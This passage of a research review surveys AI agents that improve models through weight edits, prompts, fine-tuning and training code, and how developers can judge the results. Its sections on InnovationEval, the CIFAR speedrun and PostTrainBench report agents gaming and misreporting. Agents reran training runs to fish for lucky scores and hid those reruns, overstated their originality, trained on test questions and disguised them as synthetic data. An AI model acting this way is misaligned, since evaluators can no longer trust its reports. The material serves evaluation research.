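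*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested agents on 42 tasks of this kind. The best agents could read small networks and write working controllers without running them, but they couldn't yet reliably repair language models or tell impossible edits from difficult ones.

### Copying and checking a weight edit

Astra's edit is easier to copy than an OPAL run, since anyone can download the changed weights and apply them. Takehi and colleagues also released complete logs, including Astra's code and summaries of its reasoning. But the same edited weights scored 48.1% in Takehi and colleagues' test and 51.7% in Yang and colleagues' test. That 3.6-point difference is larger than the edit's 3.1-point lead over turning thinking off.

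The search itself is much harder to reproduce. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once at each request limit, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. With 25 requests instead of 50, it reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. When Yang and colleagues gave a similar task to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both agents found different edits, with gains of 35.1 and 25.7 points.

A reviewer can learn from a training recipe which data and objective shaped the model, but with only a list of 131,072 changed numbers, the reviewer has to rely on the agent's explanation or work out the purpose independently. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent may find a successful edit by search without understanding why it works. The edit may also affect much more than its target. Astra was working on mathematics, but Qwen's score on an instruction-following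 test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. That side effect was welcome, but a developer would have to retest the model broadly to find a harmful one.

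## What does access to training code add to prompting and fixed fine-tuning?

Access to training code lets an agent do things that no prompt or exposed setting allows, such as replacing the optimiser or training a new model from scratch. Its measured advantage over prompting and fixed fine-tuning is much smaller when the goal is to improve an existing small model on a particular test, and in some comparisons it disappears. No published study appears to have given one agent the same task and budget at every level of access, so the evidence comes from partial comparisons.

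### A few examples against ten hours of training

PostTrainBench, in which agents post-train a small model for one test at a time, includes a very cheap alternative. Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompts of the untrained base models, and the average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1%. The best agent in the March results, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2% by training. The examples alone therefore gave

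(18.1 − 7.5) ÷ (23.2 − 7.5) = 10.6 ÷ 15.7 ≈ 68%

of the gain. That share falls as agents improve. The best agent in the ICML 2026 results from Rank and colleagues scored 27.9%, which brings it down to 10.6 ÷ 20.4, or 52%. Measured against the makers' own post-trained versions, at 51.1%, it is only 24%.

The examples probably don't account for all of the 10.6 points, because the few-shot runs also left out the chat template that every other run used. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, the ordinary prompt already contains ten worked examples, yet the base models scored 20.4% with the template and 45.0% in the few-shot runs without it. That difference alone accounts for 2.3 of the 10.6 points.

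The results for individual tests are more surprising than the average.

| Test | Examples in the prompt (%) | After training by Opus 4.6 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls) | 1.7 | 75.9 | +74.2 |
| GPQA | 22.6 | 25.5 | +2.9 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 7.2 | 7.8 | +0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.1 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 19.1 | 18.8 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K | 45.0 | 41.0 | −4.0 |
| HumanEval | 31.5 | 24.7 | −6.8 |

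With the function-calling test excluded and the other six weights rescaled to add up to 1, few-shot prompting scores 19.4% and the models trained by Opus 4.6 score 18.9%. Opus 4.6's entire lead over a simple prompt therefore came from that one test. The few-shot score on it is so low that the prompt format may be part of the cause, and a careful prompt with a program to repair malformed calls might have scored much higher. PostTrainBench can't test this because it doesn't let agents change the prompt.

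Training also cost more. Across all 28 runs, Opus 4.6's model calls cost $600 to $750 and the processors cost up to $840, which adds up to at most $57 per run.

### What a fixed fine-tuning service already allows

Nobody has repeated PostTrainBench with agents limited to a hosted fine-tuning service, but the limit probably wouldn't have hurt results much, because the original agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which hosted services offer. A hosted service also packs the examples and applies the chat template itself, which would have prevented some of the mistakes that AutoTrainess was built to avoid.

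Athanor, the four-agent project that trained one general model, made better use of the extra freedom. It reduced looping by training on greedy answers. The hosted services described earlier have no option for this, though a Tinker user could probably write the code for it. Averaging the agents' models required downloadable weights but no changes to the training code.

### Prompt evolution against reinforcement learning

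The best-known result in favour of leaving the weights unchanged comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which compared an automatic prompt writer with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the weights. In GEPA, a language model reads the record of each attempt at a task, including the reasoning and any error messages, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The method keeps several prompts that succeed on different examples so that it can combine them. It beat GRPO by up to about 20 percentage points and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts.

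A failed attempt at the calendar task shows why this can work. GRPO would reduce the attempt to a reward of 0, but the full record shows that the model wrote "half past three" where the function needed "15:30". Adding one sentence to the prompt might fix that.

However, GEPA was compared with a fixed reinforcement-learning recipe. An agent with access to the training code could have changed the recipe, as one of Athanor's agents did. Prompting is also limited to abilities the model already has.

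### AIDE²: improving an agent through its own software

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the same idea to the whole of an agent's software. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and a score to improve, and works until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first agent's program and proposes a rewrite. The new version then attempts T tasks, and its grade is its average score on data it never sees:

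g = (1/T) × (sum of the private scores on the T tasks)

The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises the best grade so far. The inner agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so its own weights never changed. (Some of its tasks did involve training other, smaller models.)

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 of a production agent that people had developed over two years. In two more runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

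The accepted rewrites changed how the agent searches and how much of its history goes into each prompt. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring program. The final one divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best program so far. The original also put its entire history into each prompt, while the final agent uses a short summary and adds recurring error messages when at least 15% of its recent programs have crashed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the same money could pay for more attempts.

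Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Benchmark | Original agent | After rewrite at step 47 | Final agent | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
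| FML-Bench, research code (% improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2, forecasting (skill gain) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The lead over the human-designed agent is clear on ALE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because none of the selection tasks resembled forecasting, but it comes from three runs on a single task. On a separate test of GPU code, the rate at which the agents produced code that crashed or lost most of its speed-up inside a real training program fell from 55% to 32%.

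The new software also worked with other models. At $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final software, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original. Part of that gain came from fixing a basic fault, as 48 of the original agent's runs in this comparison stopped early when their prompts outgrew the context window. On MLE-Bench, the new software made no clear difference to Fable 5.

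AIDE² shows how much an agent can gain without any change to its weights. Srikanth and colleagues did not try retraining Gemini 3 Flash, so the paper doesn't show whether that would have gained less. When they tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents, it finished with an average grade of 0.780, against 0.782 for the human-designed agent, with three runs each.

### Fourteen settings against the whole file

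The closest thing to a controlled comparison of access levels comes from pretraining. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) used Karpathy's autoresearch task. A program extracted 14 settings from the training file, including the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates. The classical methods and one agent could change only these settings, within ranges that people had chosen. Another agent could rewrite the whole file. Every method had 24 hours of training time on one processor, divided into five-minute trials, with three repeats.

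One classical method, TPE (the tree-structured Parzen estimator), divides past trials into a good group and the rest, then tries settings whose estimated frequency in the good group is high relative to the rest. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it moves and reshapes towards the settings that gave the best results.

All methods started at about 0.991 bits per byte.

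| Method | Can change | Best score, average of three runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All of the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All of the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
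| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

The Qwen3.5-27B agent improved the score by about 0.010 with access to the training code, but by less than 0.001 when it could change only 14 settings. TPE gained 0.014 from the same 14 settings, so they allowed much larger improvements than the restricted agent found. That agent made only small changes in a narrow range and did worse than random search.

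With a stronger model, the advantage of code access disappeared. In later runs with five repeats, Opus 4.6 reached 0.9753 when it could edit the code and 0.9757 when it could change only the 14 settings. TPE averaged 0.9755 over eight repeats. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs.

Weak models could hardly use the training code. Qwen3.5-0.8B gained nothing from editing it, and 87 to 94% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's trials failed, mostly because its code crashed.

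The best method combined a language model with classical search and did not edit the training code. CMA-ES proposed the settings, and in 30% of trials the language model received the proposal along with CMA-ES's current distribution and could change the proposed settings. In one successful trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 133,143 tokens and long attention windows in every layer. The language model changed the batch to 131,072 tokens, a power of two that suits the hardware, and the long windows to short ones. Giving the language model more control didn't always help, and the score worsened to 0.9902 when Qwen3.5-27B handled 80% of the trials.

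These experiments probably underrate agents that edit code. Ferreira and colleagues gave the agents no tools, so each had to return a complete new file in a single reply, without testing it or looking anything up. The study also covers only one short task, with a starting recipe that was already good.

### Gains outside the list

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of Claude Sonnet agents that worked on the same kind of training file and made changes on and off the list of 14 settings. Halving the batch, which is on the list, lowered the score by 0.0090. The agents also applied Muon's polynomial four times instead of five, halved the length of the short attention windows, and removed a 2% safety margin from the optimiser. These three changes, none of which is on the list, together lowered the score by 0.0022. A person could add these settings to the list, but would first have to realise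 that they mattered.

Ning and colleagues point to a similar pattern in MLGym, a 2025 set of research tasks, where agents' gains often came from tuning hyperparameters rather than from new algorithms or architectures. On tasks like these, giving agents more settings to adjust may provide much of the benefit of code access.

Other gains do require access to the training code. An agent that could only set learning rates and batch sizes could not have made the optimiser changes behind Claude Fable 5's speedrun result. Mirendil's project began without a model, so there was nothing to prompt or fine-tune.

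doubleAI's code layers are a less certain example. Their largest gain was on standard algorithms, and a developer could let the model call an ordinary program to run those, which takes only prompt access.

### Cost, reversal and reuse

The levels also differ in what happens after the agent has found an improvement.

| | Prompt and agent software | Hosted fine-tuning | Training code | Direct weight edit |
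|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Search, then longer requests | Examples and a few training jobs | Many training runs | Search, without training |
| To undo it | Restore the old text or program | Switch back to the original model | Restore the old weights as well as the code | Restore the changed numbers |
| To move it to another model | Copy it and test again | Train again on the same examples | Adapt the recipe and train again | Usually search again |
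| What a reviewer can read | Everything the agent changed | The examples and settings | The code and data | Only numbers, without the agent's notes |

A fine-tuning job on a few thousand examples can cost a few dollars, while Athanor's search cost about $11,800. *A-Train* (2026), which describes an agent that makes training programs more efficient, treats such spending as an investment that has to pay for itself over repeated runs:

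number of runs × saving per run > cost of the search

If a search costs $10,000 and saves 10% of a $500 training run, a developer has to train 200 times to break even. The same percentage saves $100,000 on a single $1 million run. A-Train also keeps a library of verified changes, with notes on when each one helped or failed, so that later searches can build on earlier results.

Changes to training code can carry over to larger models, as those from Karpathy's two-day run did. A prompt or scaffold is easier to move between models, as AIDE²'s results with three different models show, because moving it requires no training. A LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on, but its training examples remain useful for longer. This matters to OpenAI's fine-tuning customers, who will soon be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs there.

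Readable changes can still be hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which parts of AIDE²'s final program produce its gains. One of its rules penalises unusually high scores, to avoid choosing a program that scored well only by luck. When they replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed which program the agent chose.

### Choosing a level

Prompt access is usually the best place to start when the model sometimes succeeds at the task, or when its mistakes come from unclear instructions or the wrong format. It is also the best choice for a developer who expects to change models soon. The calendar company, for example, could first rewrite its function descriptions and return malformed calls to the model for correction.

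Hosted fine-tuning is worthwhile when prompt changes stop helping and the developer has good examples of what the model should do. It is also worthwhile when a system handles so many requests that repeating long instructions in each one costs more than training. If the company's model still confused similar functions after the prompt changes, fine-tuning it on 4,000 correct calls would be a sensible next step.

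Access to training code makes sense when no existing setting can make the required change, or when the aim is to improve training itself. The developer also needs a capable agent, a reliable evaluator and enough future runs to justify the search. Tuning the obvious settings with TPE or a similar method is worthwhile before letting the agent edit the whole file, because it needs no language model and gives the agent a score to beat.

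Direct weight editing has the narrowest use. It may suit a fault that an agent can trace to a few parts of a network, when training is unavailable or too expensive. Even then, developers should first try changing how the model generates text, because turning off thinking mode worked almost as well as GPT-6 Astra's edit on MATH-500.

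## Do agents invent new training methods or reuse known ones?

Research agents mostly reuse known training methods, which they tune well and often combine well. When Epoch AI asked agents to match a specific new method by human researchers, they fell far short, though that test predates the models released in November 2026.

Tuning, recombining and originating are three separate abilities. Tuning means changing a value already in the recipe, such as the learning rate of Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun. Recombining means joining known techniques in a new arrangement, as Claude did in the spring speedrun when it used a Muon variant for some matrices and SOAP for others. Originating means devising a mechanism that nobody has published, as Muon's inventors did. The line between recombining and originating is blurred, since Muon relies on an old method for approximating UVᵀ.

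### Tuning

The best agents can now tune as well as specialists. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours to choose the mixture of training data for a 2-billion-weight model that handles both images and text. The network, the training code and the evaluation stayed fixed. The agent's mixture scored 62.8% overall, compared with 58.8% for the best mixture that Hugging Face's own team had found in more than 200,000 H100-hours of experiments. The agent could build on that team's findings, so comparing the compute totals isn't a fair measure of efficiency. But it also ran experiments to challenge some of those findings, and it uncovered flaws in the benchmarks.

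Weaker agents can tune hyperparameters worse than random selection does. The blog post *research loops* describes running a loop like Karpathy's ten times with each model and comparing the results with those from randomly picked hyperparameter values. GPT-5.5 steadily improved its score, while GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the random picks.

### Recombining

Prime Intellect suspected that the agents in its spring speedrun had few new ideas because they focused on other people's submissions. The August agents had no internet access but still arrived at techniques close to published ones, presumably because they had learned the published ones in training.

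The most original work in those runs was adapting known ideas. One agent wrote a version of Muon, which it called SemanticMuon, that treats attention matrices differently according to their role. It then wrote a function that switched off one part of this treatment at a time to find out which parts mattered.

DeepSeek V4 Pro used a small simulation to compare update rules for a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales gradients before each step. Its first target was impossible because the simulated gradients were 16 by 8 matrices. Multiplying one by its own transpose gives a 16 by 16 matrix of rank at most 8, which cannot equal the identity matrix. The agent switched to the 8 by 8 product, then noticed that its normalisation had removed the scale it was trying to measure. The agent did real mathematical work, but the family of preconditioners it studied was already in the literature.

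A speedrun on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, shows how quickly agents are improving at this kind of work. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gave three models the fastest known program, which trains a classifier to 94% accuracy in 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it and had to start from a slower program. Claude Fable 5 beat the record, but the title also refers to specification gaming, or exploiting loopholes in a task, so this result alone is weak evidence of invention.

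People have adopted some of the changes that agents found. Each record in the main NanoGPT speedrun is a new version of the training code that later contestants build on. Four records credit an agent. In one, Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting called `window_size`, a bug that people had missed for months. The other changes included a faster routine for computing the loss and better use of memory. All four records also credit a person, and none lists how much compute the agent used or how often it failed.

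No training method devised by an agent appears to have spread like Muon, which began as a contest entry and was then used by other companies to train large models. Chai trained all four of the coding models in SWE-PreTrain with the recipe from an automated search, but Chai also ran the search, so this isn't independent adoption. Google used a faster operation found by AlphaEvolve to train Gemini in 2025, which saved time but didn't change how the model learned.

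### InnovationEval: rediscovering a hidden method

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether agents can invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Owen and Bye picked a training method from a recent paper that the agents had never seen and asked the agents to develop something new that would perform as well. Each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. *ResearchGym* (2026) had already built similar tests from several 2025 papers by keeping each paper's data and baselines and withholding its main method. It allows only one GPU for up to 24 hours.

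The hidden method was self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). It addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether or not that token was part of the mistake. In SDPO, the model answers a question and receives feedback, such as a correct solution. The same model then rereads its answer with the feedback in its prompt, and its predictions on this second reading serve as the teacher. Training pulls the predictions made without feedback towards those made with it:

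loss = Σₜ KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ)

Here Pₜ is the model's probability distribution for the token at position t without the feedback, Qₜ is its distribution with the feedback, and KL measures how far Pₜ is from Qₜ. Training treats Qₜ as fixed. The method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

Suppose the calendar model writes `start="16:30"` for an appointment at half past three, and the feedback gives the right time. GRPO would make the whole call less likely, including the correct title. Under SDPO, each possible token gets its own advantage, approximately

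advantage = ln(Q ÷ P)

If the feedback lowers the probability of "16" from 0.60 to 0.02 and raises that of "15" from 0.30 to 0.95, their advantages are −3.4 and +1.2. The probabilities for the title barely change, so its advantages stay near zero. The SDPO paper also tested a version that uses the feedback but assigns credit as coarsely as GRPO. This version beat GRPO, and the full version beat both, so the feedback and the finer credit each helped.

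The table shows how the agents did. The 35% and 15% are shares of SDPO's improvement over the existing method.

| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Reused earlier methods | 35%, or 15% after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Developed a technique that didn't help | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Rebuilt part of SDPO | Highest score of any agent, but below SDPO |
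| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it | Below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Received the paper's text | Worked from the paper | Below SDPO |

The 35% figure is generous because GPT-5.6 Sol's method made training much slower and part of it broke the task's rules. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the allowed part of the method, the figure fell to 15%.

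Both of the original agents also inflated their scores. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky result. Their transcripts show that both knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and only for some of the measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but they excluded the gains.

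Both agents also overstated their originality in their write-ups. They described their mechanisms at length, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the published methods they had drawn on in their reasoning.

The results for the newer models are more surprising because those models had probably already seen SDPO. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several failed experiments, much as weaker agents in the speedrun dropped good ideas after a bad run. So besides having trouble thinking of the method, these agents struggled to make a known method work in a new program, where a poor setting or a small error can hide its benefit.

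InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, which was a successful one. Owen and Bye compared the agents with the published result, not with other researchers given the same task and computing budget. Many competent people would probably also fail to come up with something as good as SDPO. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If that limit applied during InnovationEval, Fable 5's score understates what the underlying model can do.

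### The shadow evaluations

InnovationEval helped its agents by giving them a score to raise. Kirgis and colleagues provided no such score in their summer 2026 "shadow evaluations", which gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the structure of a language model's personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs from the data a model was built for.

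Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, separate credits for graphics processors, and six days, including a one-day extension. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were sensible. The researchers found them similar to their own early approaches. The trouble came when those hypotheses ran into difficulty, and five failures recurred:

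1. Poor judgement about evidence. The agents rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented the negative results as findings.
2. Uncreative responses to criticism. AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the researchers later raised. The agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
3. Little backtracking. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one.
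4. Poor use of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
5. Drifting from instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the earlier mistakes. This agent found a more realistic dataset but repeated most of them. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

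The agents did not inflate their results here, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This differs markedly from InnovationEval, perhaps because there was no single number that a lucky run could raise.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the graders' main complaints, such as unrepresentative data and conclusions that didn't follow, would count against any paper.

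### Better experiments, but not yet better questions

A newer model does much better when someone else chooses the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight unpublished research tasks. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so differences in programming skill mattered less. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each task as the standard.

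The main measure is how much compute a model needs to reach the expert's score. A model that needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43% of the expert's compute, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. The multiplier's 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

Sherburn estimates that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores show no sign of acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Models are therefore reaching a given result much more efficiently, but their best results are still improving at about the old rate.

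TasteVal does not cover the choice of problem, which a test from political science suggests is harder for current models. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. In November 2026, the newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Machine learning may be different, but agents in the shadow evaluations had a similar problem. They could run experiments but had trouble deciding which ones were worth running.

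Another test from November also leaves more decisions to the agent. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges in which agents have 12 hours and must devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

These results could go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure. This problem is acute for InnovationEval, because once a model has learned about SDPO in training, the test no longer shows whether it could have invented the method. Epoch AI therefore needs a new unseen paper for each generation of models.

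### Does recombination count as invention?

In PreTrainBench, an agent trains a language model from scratch. It can score well without a single new idea by recalling a standard architecture, a good optimiser and a sensible data mixture and combining them competently. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can engineer and recombine known methods, but little evidence that it can invent new ones.

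The usual reply is that people also make most of their progress by recombining. The NanoGPT speedrun supports this. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a speed-up of about 31 times. Sorting the records by where each idea came from takes some judgement, but roughly:

| Source of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
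| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to about the total. Muon, which spread across the industry, is part of the smallest factor, in the last row. Its value outside the contest was much greater than its effect on this record, which a table like this can't show.

SDPO also builds on earlier methods. Researchers were already training a student model to imitate a teacher's predictions on the student's own answers, and they knew that models could use feedback placed in a prompt. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) describes how SDPO combines the two and removes the need for an external teacher. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) then combines SDPO with GRPO, sending correct answers to GRPO and, when feedback is available, wrong ones to SDPO. The newsletter Import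 AI (2026) lists chaining techniques as one of the key skills of AI research.

That reply defends recombination as a kind of research, but it doesn't excuse the agents' weak results in InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol was free to combine any methods it knew, and it still achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. It didn't find a combination that worked well, and inventing a new mechanism was only one way it could have done better.

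People also disagree about how far recombination can take AI. According to The Decoder, Richard Sutton is among those who think self-improving AI may need something more, and he has founded a start-up to work on it. Results in mathematics are strong evidence that language models can find something new. GPT-5.6 Sol disproved a 30-year-old conjecture in statistics in 90 minutes, and Hall and Myers describe AI as solving extremely complex open problems at a remarkable pace. But a mathematician or a proof checker can confirm a proof without running an experiment, whereas an agent needs hours of computing to test a new training method, and the results are noisy.

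The best candidate for a new training method is the phantom gradient, the measure of unmet demand that doubleAI's agent devised. Other researchers could settle whether it is in the same class as Muon by reproducing the gains and checking how much it adds to existing ways of deciding where a network should grow.

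## How can developers tell whether the resulting model is better?

A higher score can come from luck, test questions in the training data, a training method that works well only for small models, or a gain in one skill at the expense of others. Developers can test for each of these separately. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments makes all four more likely, because each experiment is another chance to get a high score for one of these reasons.

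### Lucky winners

Two runs of the same recipe give slightly different scores, mainly because they start from different random weights. Kbediako (2026) trained a small language model three times, for ten minutes each, as an entry in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest (*mHC-lite Residual Mixing + Attention Sink Local Probe*). The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.0015 bits per byte.

Suppose an agent tries 100 edits that do nothing and runs each one once. On average, the best of them will seem to improve the score by

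2.5σ = 2.5 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.0038 bits per byte

Many real improvements are smaller than that. For example, three of the AutoScientists edits described earlier lowered the score by only 0.0022 in total.

One of the 15 edits that Karpathy's autoresearch agent kept was pure selection of this kind. It only changed the random seed, from 42 to 137. The new seed didn't help in a later session.

This effect grows slowly with the number of attempts. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured it on 2,047 datasets, using a score that runs from 0 to 1. Reporting the best of 10 seeds inflated the score by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 inflated it by 0.026. The second figure is about 1.6 times the first, as expected for normally distributed noise.

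More runs help, but it matters which recipes get them. The table uses Kbediako's σ, and its first three rows apply when the developer already knows the original recipe's average score.

| Procedure | Training runs | Apparent gain of the best of 100 useless edits |
|---|---|---|
| One run per edit | 100 | 0.0038 |
| Three runs per edit, averaged | 300 | 0.0022 |
| Eight runs per edit, averaged | 800 | 0.0013 |
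| One run per edit, then eight fresh runs each of the winner and the original | 116 | 0 on average, give or take 0.0008 |

Averaging n runs of each candidate divides the noise by √n, which shrinks the false gain from picking the highest score but doesn't remove it. Rerunning the winner and the original with new seeds does remove it, because the luck that raised the winner's score doesn't carry over. This also takes much less compute than repeating the runs for every candidate.

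The developer has to choose the new seeds in advance and count every run. Otherwise an agent can repeat the confirmation until it gets a good result, much as the agents in InnovationEval did with their reruns. Prime Intellect fixed the seeds in its August speedrun partly because models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

Even a strict pass mark becomes less reliable when an agent tests many recipes. The speedrun's public rules, copied in *modded nanogpt*, require enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that a recipe meets the target loss. A recipe that falls just short will pass 1% of the time. If an agent tests 100 such recipes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With Prime Intellect's one-in-a-thousand rule, the chance is about 10%.

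### How much noise is there?

Developers need to measure σ on their own task because estimates from other work differ. Kbediako's figure is equivalent to about 0.0025 nats per token. Prime Intellect's pass mark for an eight-run average is 0.00141 nats below the target, which implies a σ of about 0.0013. Five runs of a tiny model in *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) give about 0.0033. An estimate from only three runs, like Kbediako's, is also very rough, and the true value could be half or six times as large.

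The Parameter Golf contest required a new record to beat the previous one by at least 0.005 nats, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. That is about 0.003 bits per byte with Kbediako's tokenizer (the documentation gives 0.0072, which is in bits per token). The specialist agents that Ning and colleagues ran on this contest lowered the score by a total of 0.0088 bits per byte, nearly three times the minimum. But that total came from 36 steps averaging 0.00024 each, so single runs could hardly show which edits helped.

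Removing edits one at a time, as the agents did in the spring speedrun, is a good way to check a long series of edits. Prime Intellect reports that these checks made up only about 5% of the runs.

Most searches mix useless edits with slightly useful ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to this case. If the true effects of the edits have a standard deviation of s, the share of the winner's lead over the average edit that is real is, on average,

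s² ÷ (s² + σ²)

If s is half of σ, the share is 20%. With Kbediako's σ, the best of 100 edits would appear to beat the average edit by 0.0042 but would really beat it by about 0.0008.

Hu and Tang tested loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions while their weights stayed fixed. When the loop chose among rewrites using the same 16 questions each time, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions the loop had not used removed the bias on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

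Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't produce better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher. Using fresh questions therefore makes the reported gain more trustworthy, but doesn't necessarily help the search find better instructions.

### A better recipe or a better model?

Post-training can be much noisier than pretraining. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three models trained by the same method with different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the mathematics test MATH-500. Retesting one of these models would give nearly the same score each time and reveal none of this variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a test of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of 3.4 points, while the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

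Whether developers need repeated training runs depends on what they want to claim. A company that plans to deploy one particular model can choose the one that scored 74.9%, as long as it confirms the score on fresh questions. But one result doesn't show that the training method usually produces models that good, so an agent's recipe needs repeated runs if anyone is going to use it again.

### Test questions in the training data

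A model that has trained on the test questions can score well without learning the skill they test. PostTrainBench forbids this training, and Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the code from each run. In their extended evaluation, the audit produced 23 flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer in the March results, received 12 of them in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, received none.

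Eight of Opus 4.6's flags came from its 12 runs on HumanEval, the Python test. Flagged runs get only the base model's score, which may help explain why Opus 4.6 did worse on this test than untrained models given a few examples in their prompts.

The violations took several forms:

- Some agents trained directly on the test. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test GPQA and repeated them ten times.
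- Some copied test questions into their own scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 once changed the function names and left the problems otherwise identical.
- Some studied the test questions that the model had failed, or the scoring criteria, and wrote training examples to match.
- Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that already contained problems derived from HumanEval.
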